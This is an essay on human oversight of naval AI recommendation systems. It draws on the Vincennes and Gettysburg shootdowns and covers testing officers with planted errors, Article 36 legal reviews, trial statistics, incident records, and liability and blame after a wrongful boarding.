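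The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. In the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence had the same figures in front of him but did not look at them. He said he "had no reason to doubt" the sailors who made the reports. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who expect an attack unconsciously reject information that does not fit that expectation.

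The conditions made that easier. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment to the floor. About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire, and Crist estimated that the captain had less than a minute to decide.

The equipment contributed in other ways. The captain's large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so he depended on others to report it. The aircraft's track number also changed from 4474 to 4131 when the Vincennes adopted the number used by another ship. A British warship later used 4474 for a friendly jet more than 100 miles away. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* repeats a later explanation that the captain asked about 4474 and got the altitude of that jet, which was descending. If so, the numbering was part of the cause, but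 the official investigators could not reconcile the reports of descent with the data.

The two senior reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the final report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not decided the outcome, because the aircraft was close, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its true height. If Crowe was right, a better display would not have saved the airliner unless someone had also questioned the assumption that it was hostile, which came from a standing order classifying every aircraft from Iran as "assumed enemy".

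The crew trusted one another over a machine that was recording the altitude correctly, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense. Warning them to be more sceptical of software would not have helped. They needed someone to look at the altitude and say it aloud. Two men on a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, recalled seeing the aircraft climb and judging it to be a civilian pilgrimage flight. They said they had told the officer in charge, who did not remember hearing it.

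Asking headquarters did not provide an independent check either. The captain reported an incoming F-14 and asked to engage it. The commander agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first, but had no time to verify the identification. The approval therefore relied on the same wrong report and added no evidence that the aircraft was an F-14.

### The Gettysburg

The USS Gettysburg's downing of an American fighter in December 2024 involved equipment faults, but the navy's official explanation focuses on human failures. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the downing to a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague seems to be making a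 mistake.

The equipment had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, suffered regular outages, and the ship's IFF system repeatedly broke down, Air Force Times reports. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that the cruiser's radar had limits and that an early-warning aircraft's radar was also having problems. These faults simultaneously removed several of the usual ways to recognise a friendly jet.

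According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch in the ship's combat centre had just changed, and the new operators did not know that the IFF system was faulty. The returning fighters appeared as unknown contacts, even though "multiple data points" should have shown that they were friendly. It was the crew who then decided that the jets were Houthi anti-ship missiles. Business Insider reports that the ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

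The strike group's commanders had done little about the IFF failures, and the cruiser had been in the region for only four days. Navy officials called the shootdown preventable despite the pressure of combat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). That seems right, because the simplest remedy was to tell the incoming watch that the IFF system was broken. An operator who knows this will not treat the lack of a friendly reply as evidence of an enemy.

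A maritime recommendation system could fail in the same way if its AIS receiver stopped working. Every ship nearby would seem to have gone silent, and software that treats silence as suspicious could recommend stopping all of them. The screen should show "receiver down" beside each contact, and the software should stop treating silence as suspicious until the receiver works again.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines air defence incidents in the US Army and Navy alongside accidents involving Tesla, Boeing and Airbus, and recommends reducing automation bias through training, design and procedures. All three would have helped on these two cruisers, although automation bias explains neither shootdown well. Designers could have put altitude on the Vincennes's large screens. With a better handover, the new watch on the Gettysburg would have known about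 the faulty IFF. Both crews needed more practice in challenging a confident colleague.

### A test with planted errors

Accidents show what can go wrong, but a navy also needs to know how often its officers would stop a wrong recommendation. It can test this by planting errors. For example, officers could review 200 simulated recommendations, including 40 that testers have made wrong.

| Recommendation | Accepted | Rejected | Share accepted |
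|---|---|---|---|
| Right (160) | 150 | 10 | 93.75% |
| Wrong (40) | 28 | 12 | 70% |

Suppose the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time in service, so that 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If the officers behave as they did in the test, they approve about 891 of the 950 right recommendations and 35 of the 50 wrong ones. About 3.8 per cent of the 926 approved actions are then wrong, compared with 5 per cent if no officer reviewed them, so requiring approval removes little of the error.

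The general formula is short. If *e* is the software's error rate, *w* the share of wrong recommendations that officers accept and *r* the share of right ones they accept, then the share of approved actions that are wrong is

*ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*).

If *w* and *r* are equal, this comes to *e*, the software's own error rate. An officer who rejects recommendations at random therefore leaves the error rate among approved actions unchanged, however many are rejected. The rate falls only if officers accept a smaller share of the wrong recommendations than of the right ones. To cut it from 3.8 per cent to 1 per cent while accepting the same share of right recommendations, the officers in this test would have to accept only about seven of the 40 wrong ones.

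The officers stop 15 of 50 wrong actions, but they also reject about 59 right recommendations, roughly four for every error they stop. That trade is reasonable for disabling fire, because each of those 15 errors could have killed someone, but it is a poor one when the error would only be a mistaken radio question.

The result is also uncertain because the test included only 40 wrong recommendations. Assuming that the decisions are independent, the officers' true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 82 per cent, which would put the share of wrong actions in service between about 3.0 and 4.4 per cent. If the testers had planted errors at the real rate of 5 per cent, they would have had only ten wrong cases and a much less precise estimate.

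Planting many errors may make the test overstate how well officers catch them, because an officer who sees a bad recommendation in one case out of five will probably stay more alert than one who sees it in one out of twenty. Testers can reduce this effect by spreading the errors over weeks of ordinary training and not announcing them.

Airport security systems test screeners by projecting false images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A navy could test operators in a similar way by placing an invented ship in the queue of vessels to question by radio, then deleting it before anyone makes the call. It should never do this with recommendations to fire, because an officer might mistake a real ship for a test and approve the shot. Those tests belong in a simulator.

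### What an assessor should measure

A navy cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether its officers reject wrong recommendations, though it might be tempted to report only that rate because it is already in the log. The officers in the example would accept about 92.6 per cent of all recommendations in service, and would let 35 wrong actions through in every 1,000 recommendations. A second group that accepted 97 per cent of the right recommendations and none of the wrong ones would have almost the same overall acceptance rate, about 92.2 per cent.

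An assessor therefore needs at least four measurements, and should take them separately for questioning, diverting and firing.

| Measurement | How to take it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Count the planted errors that officers approve | Nearly as high as acceptance of right advice |
| Rejection of right advice | Count the sound recommendations that officers refuse in the same test | High where a refusal could cost lives |
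| Decision time | Time from the recommendation's appearance to the officer's answer | Too short to read the evidence |
| Access to independent evidence | Record which sources the officer could open, and did, that do not feed the software | Officers decide from the software's screen alone |

The last measurement helps explain the first. Suppose an officer could have found the error in 24 of the 40 wrong cases by checking the radio log or a camera, but had no way to find it in the other 16. If the officers accepted all 16 of those and 12 of the 24, that accounts for the 28 wrong recommendations they accepted. Better training or a lighter workload might help officers catch the 12, but for the 16 the navy would need another sensor, a call to the registry or a rule against firing in such cases.

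Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that a person given control without enough time or information becomes a scapegoat for design faults. An assessor who blamed the officers for all 28 mistakes would be making scapegoats of them in this way.

Decision times mean little by themselves, because an officer can stare at a screen for five minutes without checking anything. They become useful alongside the record of sources. If the radio log takes a minute to read and the officer approves in 20 seconds, the officer has not read it. Comparing the times for right and wrong recommendations also helps. If officers take no longer over the wrong ones, the errors are probably not raising doubts.

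The planted errors should resemble the ones that matter at sea. Some should involve a ship slowing too gradually for the software to detect, or a medical emergency that it has classified as "other". Others should reproduce the two cruisers' problems, with a confident colleague who misreads a figure, or with a sensor that has failed without warning. Testers should watch how the whole team handles these errors, since the person who spots the mistake may not be the one who approves the shot.

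Designers can use the same test to check whether a change to the software helps. Suppose they add explanations, and officers then accept 158 of the 160 right recommendations and 36 of the 40 wrong ones. At the 5 per cent error rate, the share of approved actions that are wrong rises from 3.8 to about 4.6 per cent, even though algorithm aversion has fallen.

Babick argues in his CIMSEC article that a tool that hides its source data cannot earn trust, because nobody can tell whether its summary has left out something important. Access to the source data is more useful than a persuasive explanation. For example, an officer who can open the original radio message might notice a mention of a sick sailor that the summary omitted.

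A separate trial should test the effect of workload. Testers could give officers ten cases in the first hour of one watch and sixty over the whole of another, then compare how often they accept wrong advice. If acceptance rises from 28 to 34 out of 40 by the end of the sixty-case watch, the navy has a reason to limit how many recommendations one person is given. Officers should also handle some cases without the software, to find out whether they have absorbed its biases or lost the skill of judging a ship themselves.

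An assessor should also track what happens after an operator refuses a recommendation. If a senior officer routinely reverses refusals, or if operators who refuse get worse evaluations, the test will overstate how many wrong actions the navy stops in practice. Some of the planted cases should therefore include a superior who presses the operator to approve quickly.

When the results are poor, a navy may want to add a second officer to approve each shot. In the example above, suppose the second officer sees the same screen and, like the first, independently catches half of the detectable errors. Together they would miss six of the 24 detectable errors and all 16 hidden ones, or 22 of the 40, compared with 28 for one officer. But the second officer would also reject some sound recommendations. If one officer instead had a camera that exposed half of the 16 hidden errors, and caught half of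 those too, 24 of the 40 would get through. The camera would therefore do about as well as the second officer, without taking another person off a tired watch.

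## Legal review before use and responsibility after a mistake

A navy can plant errors in tests to measure how often its officers catch bad recommendations. A lawyer should see those results before the navy deploys the software, because most states have agreed by treaty to check new weapons against international law before using them.

### What the treaty requires

The duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, some drafters wanted an international body to make these judgements, but the idea won little support. Each state therefore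 reviews its own weapons.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) points out that more than 170 states belong to the Protocol, yet fewer than 20 countries are publicly known to carry out reviews. The United States, Israel, Iran and India are not members. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy but denies that customary law requires it to. Israel also carries out reviews but does not call them a customary duty.

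Buchan thinks that states outside the Protocol still have a duty to review new weapons, though a narrower one, because the Geneva Conventions oblige every state to "respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law. By that argument, the US Navy must review a new weapon before fielding it, but only against humanitarian law. Members of the Protocol must start earlier, while they are still studying the weapon, and must check it against all the international law that applies to them, including human rights law.

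### Recommendations, updates and police work

A gun that disables engines is plainly a weapon, but it is less clear whether Article 36 covers a program that only recommends firing the gun, because the drafters did not define "means of warfare". Buchan adopts a common definition, under which the term covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. He therefore includes Lavender and Gospel, Israeli programs that propose people and buildings for attack, even though people make the final decision. He excludes software that a ship uses only for navigation.

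A program that proposes ships for disabling fire would count as a means of warfare under this definition. A state could reply that the program only gives advice and that the gun has already passed its review. The United States could make this argument more easily, because it reviews only weapons and weapon systems. But an officer may have little evidence beyond the program's advice, so a review of the gun alone would miss the most likely source of error.

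A program that ranks ships for radio questions is a harder case because the questions don't themselves lead anyone to fire. But an officer may still see the same score an hour later when deciding whether to shoot, so the navy should review the program for that use too or remove the score from the screen. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* describes a way to avoid the argument over definitions. Experts on cyber operations have proposed "software reviews" and "operational legal reviews" for tools whose legal category is unclear, and states could use the same reviews for AI.

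States also differ on when an update needs a new review. Britain's published policy is to review again after any change in a system's use or capability, while Australia plans to keep autonomous weapons under review throughout their service life. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change. Even a small change that leaves the code untouched can have a large effect. If a navy lowers from 90 to 80 the score at which its software recommends a stop, the software may recommend stopping twice as many law-abiding ships.

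Some updates are urgent. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that sensors no longer recognise them, and engineers must update the software quickly. Smugglers who learn to broadcast false routes would make similarly quick updates necessary at sea. Lawyers could approve certain kinds of update in advance, provided that each one passes a fixed set of tests. Any update that affects when the software recommends force should go back to the lawyers for review.

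Article 36 covers only warfare, so police equipment can fall outside it. Buchan says that a state studying a system for law enforcement must review it once the state decides on a military use. A coast guard program with no military use would therefore never require that review. However, the UN Human Rights Committee has said that protecting the right to life calls for legal reviews of new weapons, according to the legal journal JUSTICE. The committee's views do not bind states, but a coast guard has good reason to follow them because the people it might shoot are civilians.

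### How Britain reviews a weapon

In Britain, military lawyers from all three services review new weapons and give written advice at the main stages of a purchase. They first ask whether a treaty bans or restricts the weapon, then whether it can comply with general rules such as distinction. They judge the weapon by its normal or expected use rather than by every possible misuse. They also consider likely changes in the law. Britain does its own review even when it buys equipment that another country already uses.

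Reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions, which then go into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. Buchan's example is an armed vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather but badly on rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer could give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which the vehicle is reliable. For software that recommends disabling fire, the checklist might require a working AIS receiver, a live camera picture and registry data less than a day old.

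Technical certification is separate from this legal review. Commander Tuckett told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that certifying the experimental boat MADFOX for remote control took between 12 and 15 months. The Royal Navy also requires software that drives its boats to keep a lookout as well as a sailor on the bridge. Software that meets this standard may still be unable to tell whether a tanker is obeying an order to stop.

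Most reviews are secret, so outsiders can rarely check how thorough they were. Because reviews focus on normal use, reviewers can also conveniently assume that officers will read every recommendation before approving it. If the navy plans to give each officer sixty recommendations in a watch, approval without reading is part of the expected use, and the lawyers should review the software on that basis.

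### What 300 trials without a failure can prove

Suppose the software makes 300 recommendations in trials and all of them are right. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of such a perfect run would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 4.9 per cent. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence can therefore rule out error rates above about 1 per cent, but cannot rule out lower ones. For *n* trials without a failure, the highest error rate *p* that remains plausible is the solution of

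(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05,

which is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

At an error rate of 1 per cent, a fleet that receives 2,000 recommendations a month would get 20 wrong ones. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the highest plausible error rate to about 1.6 per cent.

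The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers ran ten scenarios 30 times each, and the software always gives the same answer to the same scenario, they have only ten independent trials, and an error rate of up to 26 per cent would still be plausible.

The trials must also resemble the cases the software will meet at sea. If only six of the 300 trials involved a medical emergency on board, the software could mishandle up to 39 per cent of emergencies and still plausibly get all six right. Smugglers make this worse because they look for cases the testers left out. And if the software keeps learning after the trials, the results come from an earlier version than the one in use.

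Few navies could stage 30,000 realistic interdictions. Simulation can supply that many trials, but they are useful only if the simulated ships behave like real ones. Reviewers will therefore often have to decide whether to approve software without proof that its error rate is acceptably low, and should reduce the harm that an error can do. Buchan suggests restricting such systems to defence or to predictable surroundings, or requiring direct human control. If these measures would not reduce the harm enough, the reviewer should refuse approval.

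### Records for an investigator

After the Vincennes shootdown, investigators could compare the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. A recommendation system needs fuller records than those tapes, because an investigator must also reconstruct what the officer saw.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Inputs, including radio messages, images, AIS and registry data, with the time each arrived | What information the software had |
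| Software version, settings and thresholds | Whether the lawyers had reviewed this version |
| The recommendation, its score and its stated reasons | What the software proposed |
| The officer's screen and the time each item appeared | What the officer could see, and for how long |
| Human action, including sources opened, approval or refusal, name and time | Whether anyone checked the recommendation |
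| Orders and legal authority in force | Who permitted the stop and the force |
| Warnings, shots, changes in speed, injuries | What happened to the ship and its crew |

All these records should use the same clock. The official timings of the warnings to the Touska differ by an hour. In a shorter encounter, even a one-minute discrepancy could affect whether investigators conclude that a ship was already slowing when someone approved the shot. The navy should also keep a copy ashore that the ship's crew cannot edit. An investigator can then run the saved software on the saved inputs. If its recommendation differs from the original one, something is missing from the record.

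Devitt suggests logbooks that condense uneventful hours and highlight changes or ambiguity. This would help a busy commander, but an investigator also needs the full record, because the software that condenses the log could leave out the message it misinterpreted during the incident. The campaign group Article 36 wants states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and any harm that results. Even private access to the records of their own case would help families and shipowners.

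### A wrongful boarding and a death

Suppose a frigate is looking for stateless tankers on the high seas in peacetime. Its software reports that a ship claiming the flag of the Bahamas is not on the Bahamian register. The ship joined the register nine days ago, but the navy's copy is 11 days old. The watch officer orders the ship to stop. The master stops the engine, but the loaded ship slows gradually, and the software classifies it as refusing to stop. It recommends firing to disable the ship. The officer approves after 20 seconds without checking the ship's speed, and a shell kills a Filipino engineer. The boarding team then finds a genuine certificate and a legal cargo.

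The captain had allowed watch officers to approve disabling fire on their own and knew that they cleared sixty recommendations a watch. The contract required the developer to show the age of every registry record on the screen, but the developer had left this out.

#### What the state owes

A state is responsible under international law for its navy's conduct, even when an officer exceeds orders. Software does not change this, because the navy chose to use it. UNCLOS has three rules on compensation for wrongful stops.

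| Article | When the state must pay | Does a reasonable mistake excuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| 106 | It seized a ship for piracy without adequate grounds | Yes, if the grounds were adequate at the time |
| 110(3) | It boarded a ship on a suspicion that proved unfounded, and the ship had done nothing to justify it | No |
| 111(8) | It stopped a ship outside the territorial sea when hot pursuit was not justified | Partly: good reason to believe the ship broke the law is enough, but breaking off the chase is not excused |

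Under Article 110(3), the navy must pay even if its suspicion was reasonable, so proof that the software is usually right would not help it. If the ship had switched off AIS, the navy might argue that the ship had given cause for suspicion, but that argument would be weak.

The shot is a separate wrong because it did not meet the peacetime standard for using force. The state would owe compensation for the engineer's death even if the ship had turned out to be stateless. In the *Saiga* case, ITLOS awarded the tanker's flag state about $2.1 million, including compensation for the injured. The tribunal treated the ship and everyone aboard as a unit, whatever their nationality, so the Bahamas could claim for the Filipino engineer. If the ship had been stateless, the Philippines could have claimed for him instead.

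Getting such a claim before a judge may be difficult. UNCLOS lets its members exclude disputes about military activities and some kinds of law enforcement from compulsory settlement, and the United States is not a member. In wartime, Article 110(3) would not apply to a belligerent's visit and search. Under the London Declaration of 1909, owners could claim compensation for a capture that a prize court did not uphold, unless there had been good reasons for the capture. A belligerent therefore owes less for a reasonable mistake than a navy does in peacetime.

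#### Whether anyone committed a crime

To convict a person, a prosecutor must usually prove something about that person's state of mind. In peacetime the charge would come under national law. In England, gross negligence manslaughter requires a serious and obvious risk of death and a failure bad enough to deserve criminal punishment. Someone who thought for only twenty seconds before firing a naval gun at an occupied engine room might meet that test, especially if the next screen showed the ship slowing down. US military law has a lesser offence, dereliction of duty, for which ordinary negligence can be enough.

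A war crimes conviction would be harder to get. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, the crime of attacking civilians requires intent to direct the attack against them. An officer who honestly believed that the ship was refusing to stop, and had therefore become a lawful target, would lack that intent. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, which could cover an officer who knew that the software often misread slowing ships and approved the shot anyway. Neither approach covers simple carelessness.

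The captain could face charges for his own negligence in leaving the decision to one overloaded officer. Command responsibility is a separate basis for liability, which under the Rome Statute makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. It requires a crime by a subordinate. Software cannot commit a crime, and a watch officer who made an honest mistake may not have committed one. The doctrine would fit better if the captain had learned that his officers were knowingly firing on ships that had stopped, and did nothing.

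A foreign court may also have no power to try the sailors. In 2012 two Italian marines guarding the tanker Enrica Lexie shot dead two Indian fishermen, apparently mistaking them for pirates. In 2020 an arbitral tribunal held that the marines were immune from Indian prosecution because they had acted as state officials, but that Italy must compensate India for the deaths. Italy paid, and an Italian judge later closed the criminal case. The engineer's family could likewise receive money without seeing anyone convicted.

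### Suing the government or the developer

The family may prefer to sue in the courts of the state that fired, but a state can usually be sued in its own courts only if it has consented. The main American precedent concerns Iran Air 655, the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. Relatives of some of the victims sued the United States for negligence and the makers of the Aegis combat system for faulty design. The Ninth Circuit rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

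The judges accepted that courts can examine military decisions, but they dismissed the claim against the government because federal law bars suits over combatant activities "during time of war". They held that no formal declaration of war was necessary because American and Iranian forces were fighting on a significant scale. It did not matter whether the crew had been careful or careless, and the judges said the result would have been the same if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately.

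That ruling would probably defeat many claims over the 2026 blockade of Iran, but it helps the government less with its strikes on suspected drug boats. In January, the ACLU (2026), an American civil liberties group, brought the lawsuit over the two Trinidadians, Joseph and Samaroo, under the Death on the High Seas Act and the Alien Tort Statute. CBS News' *Families of 2 men killed in Caribbean boat strike sue U.S. government* reports that the complaint quotes Trinidad's government as saying it had no information linking either man to illegal activities. A White House spokeswoman replied that the strike had hit "designated narcoterrorists" and was lawful, according to Marine Corps Times' *Families of two men killed in Caribbean boat strike sue US government* (2026).

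The families must overcome the government's immunity, and the *Koohi* judges held that neither statute waives it. If the families find a waiver elsewhere, the government may argue that the strikes took place in time of war. But the *Koohi* judges described hostilities with "the military forces of another nation", and a cartel is not a nation. *Koohi* also does not bind the Massachusetts court hearing the case.

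Private developers do not share the government's immunity, but the *Koohi* judges protected the Aegis makers, reasoning that nobody owes a duty of care to people the military directs force against in wartime. The Supreme Court narrowed contractors' protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026). A soldier injured by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan had sued Fluor, the bomber's employer, for poor supervision. The justices let the claim continue by six votes to three because Fluor had allegedly disobeyed the military's instructions.

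According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), contractors now keep this protection only for conduct that amounts to the government's own. If the American navy had told the developer to leave the age of the registry data off the screen, the engineer's family would probably lose. Here the contract required the developer to show it, so the family has a better argument under *Hencely*, but they could still lose. *Hencely* concerned a claim under South Carolina law, whereas a death on the high seas usually falls under federal maritime law. The family would also have to prove, possibly from secret records, that the missing date caused the shot.

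The dissenting justices warned that such lawsuits would draw judges into military decisions and expose sensitive documents. These are real drawbacks, but a developer that cannot be sued even when it breaks its contract has less reason to fix a known fault, and the navy may not discover the fault until someone dies.

### The responsibility gap

In this case the state pays, the officer and captain might be prosecuted, and the developer might be sued. Some philosophers think that more capable software would leave nobody who could fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for a machine's conduct only if they can control it, and that nobody can fully predict or control a machine that learns new rules as it operates. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some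 of the harm they do.

Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that when a weapon makes its own choices, there may be no one who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. The programmers cannot fairly be blamed if they warned that the weapon might act this way, the commander cannot if he could not foresee its choices, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who acts independently but cannot take full responsibility.

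One reply is that the commander is responsible for the decision to deploy. A captain who knows that a gun may wrongly fire on one ship in 100, and switches it on in a busy shipping lane, has chosen to impose that risk, even if he cannot foresee which ship it will hit. Sparrow would say that this makes him responsible for taking the risk but not for the particular killing. The disagreement is about whether blame requires foreseeing the specific act or only its general kind. People often treat the general kind as enough, as when they blame a drunk driver who could not have known whom he would hit.

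A commander is not to blame for the software's mistake if they had no fair chance to learn about the risk. Devitt states the usual conditions for blame: the person was free to decide, had the necessary knowledge and ability, and could reasonably foresee the consequences. If the navy hid poor test results from the commander, the blame belongs to whoever hid them. If everyone tested carefully and the fault was truly unforeseeable, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as can also happen when a ship's boiler fails.

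A state can be held responsible for an outcome even when no individual deserves blame, as it already can under Article 110(3). Compensation does not satisfy people who believe that every wrongful killing requires a culprit, but it lets the family get help without first finding one. The objection that nobody can be blamed is strongest against weapons that choose targets in ways their commanders cannot anticipate. It is weaker against recommendation systems, because a person approves each action and so somebody can always be blamed, sometimes unfairly.

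### The officer as a crumple zone

When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can be unfairly blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and she argues that the operator can similarly absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers.

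One often-cited example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver and the company both contributed to the death. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and they criticised Uber for poor safety management and for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

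The watch officer on the frigate is in a similar position. His name is beside the approval, but the old registry data, the missing date and the sixty recommendations came from other people. He still deserves some blame, because he could have checked the ship's speed in the log in perhaps ten seconds. He could not have found out that the register was out of date without calling the Bahamas. The captain could have called in a second officer weeks earlier. An investigator should ask what each person knew, what they could have changed, and how long that would have taken.

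If the navy's own tests had shown that officers could not detect a certain error from their screens, the navy should have to explain why it kept using the software.

### The settlement over Iran Air 655

The aftermath of Iran Air 655 shows that a state can compensate the families of people it wrongfully killed without accepting that it broke the law. The United States soon offered the families compensation, and the Pentagon cleared the crew. Judge Kleinfeld, who agreed with the result in *Koohi*, wrote in 1992 that the government had paid money but "made a point" of not acknowledging any wrongdoing.

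Iran first asked the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, to condemn the shootdown, and was unhappy with the response, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*. In May 1989 Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice under two aviation treaties. The two governments told the court in August 1994 that they were negotiating, and signed a settlement on 9 February 1996. The International Court of Justice (1996) recorded the end of the case on 22 February without deciding whether the shootdown was unlawful.

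The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million under the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*. Of this, $61.8 million was for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The rest settled other Iranian claims. According to Briscoe's *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet*, the State Department said none of the money would go to the Iranian government. The agreement records American "deep regret" over a "terrible human tragedy" but contains no admission of liability. It states that it is not a legal precedent, and it releases the United States from further claims by Iran over the case.

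The families received money that American courts had refused them, and did not have to prove negligence. But they waited more than seven years for the settlement, and no international court examined whether the navy's procedures had been lawful. A navy that kills someone by mistake should pay the family quickly, whether or not it admits liability, and should not require their silence in return. It should also publish an investigation of the software and the people who used it, because other crews will not learn about the fault from a settlement alone.
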